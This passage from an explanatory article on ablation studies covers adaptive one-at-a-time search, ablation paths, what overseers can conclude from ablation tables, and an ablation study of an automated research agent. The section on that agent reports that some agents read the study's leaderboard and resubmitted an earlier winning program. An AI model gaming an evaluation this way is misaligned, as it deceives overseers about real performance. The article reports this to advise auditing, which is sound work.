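Their invented example has seven factors with two settings each, and a higher result is better. The starting configuration gives 6.5. Changing A gives 7.5, so the experimenter keeps that change. Changing B as well gives 6.7, so the experimenter reverses it. Changing C gives 6.9, which is higher than the previous result but lower than the best so far, so the experimenter reverses that too. Changing D gives 10.1, and the remaining three changes give slightly worse results. After eight trials, the experimenter keeps the changes to A and D.

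Frey and colleagues tested this on data from 27 published full factorial experiments in engineering and science, which measured 66 outcomes. Because each experiment had tested every combination, they could look up what any search would have found. They added different amounts of artificial noise, simulated each search 1,000 times from random starting points, and compared the true results of the chosen configurations. The alternative method used the same number of runs in the smallest fractional factorial design of at least resolution III, from which the experimenter picks each factor's setting by its main effect.

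The adaptive search tended to do better when the standard deviation of the noise was below about a quarter of the standard deviation between configurations, or when interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation between configurations. With more noise and weaker interactions, the fractional factorial tended to do better because it averages over several runs.

The search does well when interactions are strong, even though it can't measure them, because it makes each comparison in a system that already includes the changes kept so far. If D works only when A has its new setting, the search tests D with that setting. The fractional factorial instead averages D's effect over configurations with both settings of A, and the engineer will discard half of those configurations.

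The comparison slightly favors the adaptive search. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-way interactions, so strong interactions can distort the fractional factorial's estimates of main effects in a way they wouldn't at resolution IV or V. Those designs often need more runs, though, so the comparison is fair for a team whose budget covers only the smallest design. Frey and colleagues also counted all unexplained variation in unrepeated experiments as interaction, which they acknowledge may overstate how strong the interactions were.

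To run the adaptive search on Liu's single-seed scores, we start from the full agent, which scores 0.210, and try switching off each component in turn. Whatever the order, the search removes planning and memory and keeps the rest. That gives the same agent as the half-fraction, with a score of 0.271, after 6 runs instead of 16. The improvement isn't just luck, since over ten seeds this agent averages 0.220 and the full agent 0.177.

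When the search starts from the bare model, the result depends on the order in which components are tried. Of the 120 possible orders, 30 lead to tool use alone (0.284) and 35 to the agent with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection (0.271). The ten worst orders lead to the agent with tool use and memory (0.180). These searches try memory first and keep it because it slightly raises the bare model's score, and they don't test removing it after adding tool use. A second pass through the components would fix this, because removing memory from that agent raises the score to 0.284.

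By the thresholds that Frey and colleagues found, Liu's agent isn't well suited to the adaptive search. The noise in a single-seed score is about half as large as the variation between the 32 agents, and interactions explain at most 8% of that variation. When tool use is always on, the noise is about as large as the differences between agents, so a single-seed search of either kind would mostly choose at random. Averaging ten seeds would bring the noise for the whole set of 32 below the threshold of a quarter, but would take ten times as many runs.

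Greedy search tries every remaining component at each step and adds the best one. It can miss the best design, because two components that help only together can both fail when tried separately. Liu argues that engineers can't rely on it, and writes that on the maths benchmark GSM8K it gets stuck at tool use alone. In the published results, however, adding reflection to tool use raises the score, and then adding structured reasoning gives the best agent, so greedy search would have found that agent.

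### What the search can't explain

Even a successful search reveals little about why the system improved. In the example with seven factors, changing D raised the result by 2.6, but D was tested only with A already changed, so its effect in the starting configuration is unknown. B and C were harmful in one configuration, but either might be useful in another. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive plan yields less information to explain the improvement.

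They also list the textbook objections, including one that people who run ablations seldom consider. An OAT experimenter runs the versions in a fixed sequence, so a gradual change in the equipment can look like the effect of whichever factor came last. The same could happen to a team testing an agent that runs on another company's language model, if that model is updated partway through. In an ordinary ablation table, running the versions in random order prevents this. In an adaptive search, the next version depends on the last result, so the best protection is to rerun the current best version from time to time.

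Another traditional rule, which Frey and colleagues attribute to the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, limits OAT to effects of at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. They found no evidence in the literature for the factor of four. For Liu's agent, the threshold would be about 0.15, and only tool use has an effect that large.

Wang, in the 2007 MIT thesis *Sequential optimization through adaptive design of experiments*, justifies the adaptive search as an efficient response to results that arrive one by one. Wang also estimates the improvement to expect from the next step, which helps an engineer decide when to stop. An engineer using a fractional factorial to estimate main effects has no such stopping point, because a half-finished design is no longer balanced.

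A sensible approach is to finish the search, rerun the chosen system with new seeds, and then do an ablation study around it to explain its performance, using an OAT table or a fractional factorial design. Presenting the search log as a cumulative ablation table would be misleading, because the team kept each change only if it gave a new best score, and some of those scores were due to chance.

### Ablation paths between two configurations

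An automatic tuner may change 50 settings at once, and the developer wants to know which changes mattered. To find out, Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, build a path from the default configuration to the tuned one. In each round, they try every remaining change separately and keep the one that gives the best result, until they reach the tuned configuration.

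If the two configurations differ in p settings, the first round tests p versions, the next p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. On Liu's scores, the path from the bare model to the full agent looks like this:

| Round | Component added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.047 |
| 1 | Tool use | 0.284 |
| 2 | Structured reasoning | 0.217 |
| 3 | Reflection | 0.271 |
| 4 | Planning | 0.254 |
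| 5 | Memory | 0.210 |

The result is a cumulative table whose order depends on the data rather than on the author's choice. It includes steps that lower the score, because the path has to end at the full agent. The flattering order in which no step lowers the score would never appear, because that order starts with memory and this one does not.

Each round compares only single changes, so Fawcett and Hoos warn that the path may miss the best combination of two or more changes. They recommend building a path in each direction. For Liu's agent, the path from the full agent back to the bare model, removing the component whose loss lowers the score least in each round, is the same path in reverse. This agreement makes the path more credible, but all the scores still come from one seed, and picking the best of several noisy scores in each round exaggerates the gains.

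Fawcett and Hoos applied the method to solvers with 26 to 76 settings for logic, planning and optimisation problems. In all five of their test cases, changing at most four settings gave more than 95% of the improvement from tuning. In *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers*, Moosbauer, Binder and colleagues (2021) searched a large space of tuning algorithms and ablated the winner. They similarly found that a fairly simple algorithm performed very well as long as a few critical settings had the right values.

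The number of runs still grows quickly. With 25 differing settings and 1,000 test problems, a path takes 325,000 runs, or about 112 days of processor time at 30 seconds each. Fawcett and Hoos reduce this by racing the candidates in each round. They start all the candidates on the same few problems and use a statistical test to eliminate the weak ones early, so that only close competitors are run on the whole test set. The same method works for an agent whose runs take little compute, provided that the candidates get the same questions in the same order.

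### When one training run uses up the budget

If a single training run uses most of the budget, a team can't afford any of these designs. The team can still ablate anything that doesn't require training, such as the prompts, tools and checks around the model. There are three main ways to save money on ablating the parts that do require training.

One option is to use past runs. A team that tuned its system has a log of configurations and scores, and can fit a regression model to it that predicts the score of any other configuration. *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates* (Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017) computed ablation paths from such predictions instead of new runs, which was between 33 and 14,727 times faster. The quality of the predictions depends on what the log covers. If every past run included a component, the log contains no information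 about removing it. It's therefore worth running the few versions on which the conclusion depends.

Another option is to use less compute per run, for example by training on less data or for fewer steps. Moosbauer and colleagues warn that this makes the scores noisier and also biases them, usually downwards. A bias that is the same for every version cancels out when the versions are compared, but the earlier experiments with datasets, optimisers and LSTMs show that the bias often differs between versions. Running the reduced experiment at several sizes shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale. For ten components, a 32-run fractional design with each run at one hundredth of the full compute uses about a third of the compute of one full-size run. Repeating the design at a three-hundredth and a thousandth brings the total to less than half.

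If the budget allows one more full-size run, removing a group of components is usually more informative than removing one. The team can remove every component whose effect was small or doubtful in the smaller experiments. If the score barely changes, the simpler system is probably good enough, and the result covers all the removals together, including their interactions. If the score drops, at least one of the components mattered at full size, but a single run can't show which. A small change could also mean that a useful component and a harmful one cancelled out. With one seed for each version, the comparison is no more precise than any other single-seed comparison.

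## Decide which conclusions the table supports

The people who have to act on an ablation table often didn't run the experiments. These overseers include conference reviewers, safety boards, regulators and managers of AI research agents. They see a few scores and a paragraph of interpretation, and may be unable to rerun anything, so they have to decide how much of the interpretation follows from the scores.

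Suppose the document assistant's engineers show an overseer a leave-one-out table. The full system answers 70% of questions correctly, compared with 47% without search, 60% without memory and 64% without the check. Here are seven claims they might make.

| Claim | Does it follow? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory matters in this system, on these questions | Yes, if the drop exceeds the noise | Repeated runs, and confirmation that the row removed only memory |
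| Memory accounts for a third of the gain | No | The other versions' scores, and a rule for dividing interactions |
| The check can go | Not from a small drop alone | A limit on the acceptable loss, and enough runs to show that the loss is below it |
| Memory and the check can both go | No | The version without either |
| These three components are all that matters | No | Tests of whatever the rows held fixed |
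| The result would be the same with a larger model | No | The same comparison at several sizes |
| We understand why memory helps | No | Tests on which rival explanations disagree |

### Shares of the gain

The full assistant beats the bare model by 30 points. Dividing each row's drop by 30 gives search 77% of the gain, memory 33% and the check 20%, for a total of 130%. Shapley values, calculated from all eight versions, add up to 100% and give search 63%, memory 18% and the check 19%. Memory's share falls by almost half, which moves it from second place to third.

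Both sets of numbers are arithmetically correct, so a percentage means little unless the paper states its rule for dividing interactions. An overseer can often ignore the percentages, because few decisions depend on them.

### Whether components can go

A small drop in score is weak evidence that a component is useless, since a noisy experiment can easily miss a modest benefit. Krishnamachari recommends a non-inferiority test for such claims. Researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, before running the experiment. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in score. The claim holds only if the largest loss in the interval is smaller than the margin.

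Over ten seeds, removing reflection from Liu's full agent raised the score by 0.004, with a standard error of 0.017. The confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.04. If the largest acceptable loss is 0.02, ten seeds aren't enough to justify removing reflection. Ruling out a larger loss would take about 28 seeds per version, even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

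Some components need less protection than this. A team can reasonably delete an expensive prompt block that has never shown a benefit, but it should keep a safety filter until a test shows that removing it does no harm.

Even a precisely measured effect of zero can be misleading if the component is a backup. Suppose an ablation shows no effect from removing one of two overlapping safety filters, so engineers delete it. If an update later breaks the other filter, the system has no protection. The ablation tested the system in normal operation, but the engineers may have installed two filters in case one failed.

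Authors who want to remove several components should test the version without all of them, because that is the system they propose to use.

### Whether the list is complete

Two extra versions of the system can test a list of important components. If the list is right, the version with only those components should match the full system's score, and the version with none of them should score no better than the older system in the headline comparison.

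Suppose a rival's assistant scores 30% on the same questions. The bare model scores 40%, so 10 points of the full system's 40-point lead come from a factor that is the same in every row, such as a better language model or more careful tuning. In the language-modelling case that Lipton and Steinhardt describe, that factor was tuning.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that every listed component matters, because a component may be redundant. The list might also differ on another task or at another scale, so an overseer should ask for the trend across model sizes before relying on a result from a small model.

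### One counterfactual is not an explanation

Each row shows what score the system would get without a particular part, in a particular setting. An explanation has to predict the scores for many such combinations of part and setting, including some that nobody has tested yet.

The 10-point drop from removing memory has at least two possible explanations. The notes may preserve facts that the assistant found earlier. Or their content may be irrelevant, and writing them may help only because it gives the assistant more computation before it answers. These explanations lead to different predictions in other experiments.

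| Test | If the notes preserve facts | If the extra writing helps |
|---|---|---|
| Turn search off | Memory adds little | Memory still helps |
| Have the model write unrelated text of the same length | The benefit disappears | The benefit remains |
| Ask questions that need only one passage | Memory adds little | Memory still helps |

The assistant's eight scores already include the result of the first test. With the check on, memory adds 10 points when search is on but only 1 when search is off. This favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra writing might also help only when there are passages to think about. The second test would distinguish between the explanations more clearly.

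An overseer can use this approach without knowing the system well, by asking the researchers what their explanation predicts for a version they haven't run and then having them run it. A leave-one-out table rarely includes such a test, because researchers choose its rows to cover the components rather than to distinguish between explanations.

### Outcomes without a column

The assistant's table measures only the share of correct answers. It doesn't show whether removing the check would make the assistant leak confidential documents or invent sources. A team that deletes every component with a zero in its row will also delete any that are essential for safety but don't affect the benchmark score.

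Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary measure and a few secondary ones in advance, and reporting them all whether or not the results favor the method. The secondary measures should include resource use, such as running time and energy. A component that helps on most tasks may also hurt in the worst cases, and an average can hide this.

Adding a safety column doesn't help much if failures are rare and the test is small. An assistant that leaks nothing in 100 trials might still leak 3% of the time, since an assistant with that leak rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. With 95% confidence, n independent trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. If removing the check raised the leak rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 questions would usually find no leaks in either version, and the overseer might conclude that the check has no effect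 on leaks.

### When one comparison is enough

The local claim is enough for some decisions. In Chong's document-answering system, removing the completeness check lowers quality by 0.24 points on the five-point scale and saves 72 seconds per query. A company that already uses the full version and wants faster answers can use this comparison to decide whether to remove the check, though more runs would help because the quality difference is less than twice its standard error. The company doesn't need to know whether the check interacts with retrieval or what share of the total improvement it provides.

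A single row is enough to support a decision when it shows the exact change being proposed, the test questions resemble the real ones, and the table measures every outcome that matters. It also helps if the company can easily reverse the decision. Deleting a second component requires a new comparison.

### Language models as ablation planners

AI agents now plan some ablations. *AblationBench* measures how well language models do this, using two tasks. In the first, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. The benchmark compares these with the ablations reported in the full paper, which total 230 across 83 papers. In the second, a model reads one of 350 complete conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which the benchmark compares with those the reviewers requested. A panel of three language models decides which proposals match.

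The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average, and 33% of its proposals matched a target. Ten doctoral students also tried the first task, with one paper each. They scored 0.66 on F1, which combines the share of targets found with the share of proposals that match, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. The student sample is small, and newer models may do better.

Models were much better at proposing removals than replacements. The modifications they proposed were often different values for a numerical setting rather than substitutes for the component. This matters because 59% of the authors' ablations were modifications, and replacing a component can lead to a different conclusion from deleting it, as with the document assistant's search. A table planned by such a model would tend to show that a system needs some kind of search, but not whether this design is any good.

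A model could score low on the benchmark because it proposed good ablations that the original papers did not include. In the paper's check of 105 proposals from GPT-5.4, 58 matched an ablation in the original papers and only 7 others were valuable, so such ablations explain little of the shortfall.

A high score would not show that a model is a good experimenter, though. The targets are ablations that authors ran or reviewers requested, and each proposal describes removing or modifying one component. A model could therefore get full marks by following the field's habit of changing one component at a time. A plan to remove two components together, or to repeat a comparison with more seeds, would score little or nothing unless it matched a target.

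### An ablation study of an AI scientist

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) ran an ablation study on an automated research agent. The agent uses the language model GLM-4.7 to write programs that find motifs, short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. In each round, it records a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changes the program, tests it, and compares the result with the prediction. Code outside the agent's control keeps the new program if it improves on the best so far and otherwise restores the old one.

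This is close to the adaptive search that Frey and colleagues studied, except that a language model chooses what to change and may change several things in one round. Smith took the idea from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a neural network's training code, runs short experiments and keeps the edits that lower the validation loss.

Smith's agent produced a program that outperformed STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets. To find out which parts of the procedure had helped, Smith then ran ten versions of the agent ten times each. The table gives the average best score after 15 rounds. The last row is a control without any rounds. For this row, Smith collected 202 independent single attempts from two of the prompts and calculated the expected best score among 15 attempts.

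| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.794 |
| Overall score instead of detailed feedback | 0.832 |
| No predictions | 0.843 |
| No running notes on causes | 0.849 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 0.854 |
| Full scaffold with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 |
| No scaffold | 0.846 |
| No scaffold, overall score only | 0.811 |
| No scaffold, but with record files | 0.850 |
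| Minimal prompt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 single attempts | 0.846 |

Seven of the ten versions did not beat single attempts made with the no-scaffold prompt. The full scaffold did worse than single attempts with either prompt, and it used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for 15 attempts. Smith had registered the opposite prediction in advance, that no ablation would beat the full scaffold, so wishful interpretation is unlikely to explain the result.

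The rows for individual components are much weaker evidence. Removing any one of the four components from the full scaffold raised the score by 0.038 to 0.060. Smith calculates that ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, and that detecting the smaller gaps between versions would take 27 to 45 runs each. The four rows also share a baseline whose runs varied more than those of any other version, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

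Adding up the rows would have poorly predicted the score without all three components. When Smith removed the predictions, the notes and the comparisons one at a time, the increases in score added up to 0.163, which suggests a score of about 0.96 without all three. The version with no scaffold, which lacks all three, scored 0.846. A baseline that was low by chance could explain part of this gap, because the additive prediction counts the baseline's error several times.

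Detailed feedback, which lists the test cases where the program did well or badly, may have opposite effects in different versions: it lowered the score by 0.038 in the full scaffold and raised it by 0.035 with no scaffold. The interaction is about −0.07, a little more than twice its standard error. A team using only the leave-one-out rows would discard the feedback, then might remove the rest of the scaffold and score 0.811 instead of the 0.846 achieved with feedback alone. However, an appendix contradicts the main text by describing the version with no scaffold as receiving only an overall score. If the appendix is right, this comparison does not measure the effect of feedback.

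Smith concludes that language-model agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". An ablation study of one agent, with one model and one task, can't support such a general claim. The minimal prompt clearly beat the single attempts on this test, which suggests that repeated rounds can help. But Smith collected no single attempts with the minimal prompt, so the prompt could explain the better result instead.

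The study also shows that a table can mislead when it omits an important outcome. The scores above come from a test with 15 synthetic cases, on which the agents received feedback. Smith then scored the programs on 53 real datasets, and the minimal prompt's lead disappeared. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the full scaffold and 0.876 for the best single attempt. In one run with no scaffold, the agent reached 1.019 on the synthetic test. Over the same run, its programs' scores on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, so choosing a program by its synthetic score would have meant picking the worst of the three on real data.

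### What a log of kept changes reveals

An automated search can produce a more complete record than a human team usually keeps. Smith's log contains each round's hypothesis, predicted range, proposed change, score and verdict, and the version history stores every accepted program, so a human can reconstruct exactly what the agent changed and which changes were kept.

The log doesn't show that the agent learned anything. In the main search, 17 of about 64 tested changes improved on the best score so far, and Smith at first took this as a sign of hypothesis-driven reasoning. But the best score so far rises in a similar way when the attempts are independent. With the full scaffold's prompt, single attempts averaged 0.764 and the expected best of 15 was 0.846, even though no attempt used the results of another.

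The written hypotheses are not reliable explanations either. In the five versions that made predictions, between 32% and 61% of results fell inside the predicted range, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. In four of those versions, most misses were below the range, so the agent's errors were usually too optimistic. A change can raise the score for a reason the agent never considered, so an overseer should treat a plausible hypothesis as a guess even when the score goes up.

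The log also doesn't show which of the 17 changes still matter. The agent tested each change in the program that existed at the time, and later changes may have made earlier ones useless. Undoing each change separately in the final program would mean testing 18 versions, including the final program itself, whereas testing every combination of changes would take 131,072. Some early changes may be impossible to undo separately because later changes depend on them, so the overseer would have to treat those changes as a group.

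The record should also cover what the agents could read. Smith's audits showed that agents in two of the single-attempt runs had read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of an earlier winning program. Smith discarded all 36 runs from the affected period. In a log with only hypotheses and scores, these copies could have looked like independent successes.

### Official guidance for models used in regulation

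Regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because they often rely on forecasts from models they didn't build. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) advises officials who assess the likely effects of new policies. It notes that modellers commonly use OAT because it takes fewer resources, but warns that the method "can be inaccurate or insufficient". It also describes global analysis, in which the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution and varies them all together.

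In the toolbox's example, a model estimates the cost of an accident at a chemical plant at between €2 billion and €20 billion. The amount of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variance, engineering variables for 15%, and weather for most of the rest. These percentages have a clear meaning, unlike those calculated from a leave-one-out table, because all the inputs varied together. They still depend on the probability distributions the modeller chose.

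The Commission's 2009 guidelines, quoted by Tarantola, already recommended studying how key parameters interact as well as how each affects the results. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017) report in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* that the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance and a 2006 Office of Management and Budget document also prescribe sensitivity analysis. They add that most published analyses still used OAT, so general guidance has not been enough to change the practice.

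One reason may be that the guidance leaves the choice of method to the modeller. *VI Model Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), from the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council, a US coalition led by state regulators, covers models of vapour intrusion, in which chemicals seep from polluted ground into buildings. It found no standard method for sensitivity analysis in the literature or in regulatory guidance, and no agreed formula for calling a sensitivity high, medium or low. An overseer who requests only "a sensitivity analysis" may therefore get an OAT table, just as one who requests "ablations" probably will.

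ITRC also recommends cautious values for inputs that are both uncertain and influential. For example, a modeller who doesn't know the soil type can assume coarse sand, which gives the highest predicted indoor pollution. Similarly, an overseer can assume that removing a component makes a system less safe until someone has measured the effect. If components interact, though, the worst setting of one may depend on the settings of the others, so checking each component separately may miss the worst case for the system.

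The Commission's toolbox treats sensitivity analysis as specific to a problem, so officials may get different results from the same model when they use it for another assessment. A company that moves its document assistant from customer service to legal research should likewise repeat the important ablations.

The toolbox also recommends sensitivity auditing when people disagree about the problem itself. An audit examines the assumptions and choices behind a model as well as its numerical inputs. For an ablation study, it would cover who chose the benchmark, how the researchers divided the system into components, and which outcomes they left out. The European Commission accepts that a full global analysis is sometimes impractical for large models, but still expects modellers to try to identify what drives their results.

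### Requests an overseer can make

An overseer can ask for most of the missing evidence without specifying a complete experimental design:

- Name the decision that the table should support, the outcomes that matter for it, and the largest acceptable loss, before running the versions.
- Provide the code or settings for both versions in every row, and the score of every run, including failed and discarded ones.
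- Rerun the final system and the most important rows with new seeds, on tasks that nobody used to choose the system.
- If the plan is to remove several components, test the system without all of them.
- Test the bare system, and explain any advantage it still has over the older system.
- Report safety failures separately from the main score, with the number of trials.
- Predict the score of an untested version that the overseer picks, then run it.
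- If AI agents ran the study, keep the scoring code and held-out tests out of their reach, record what they could read, and have someone else rerun a few rows.
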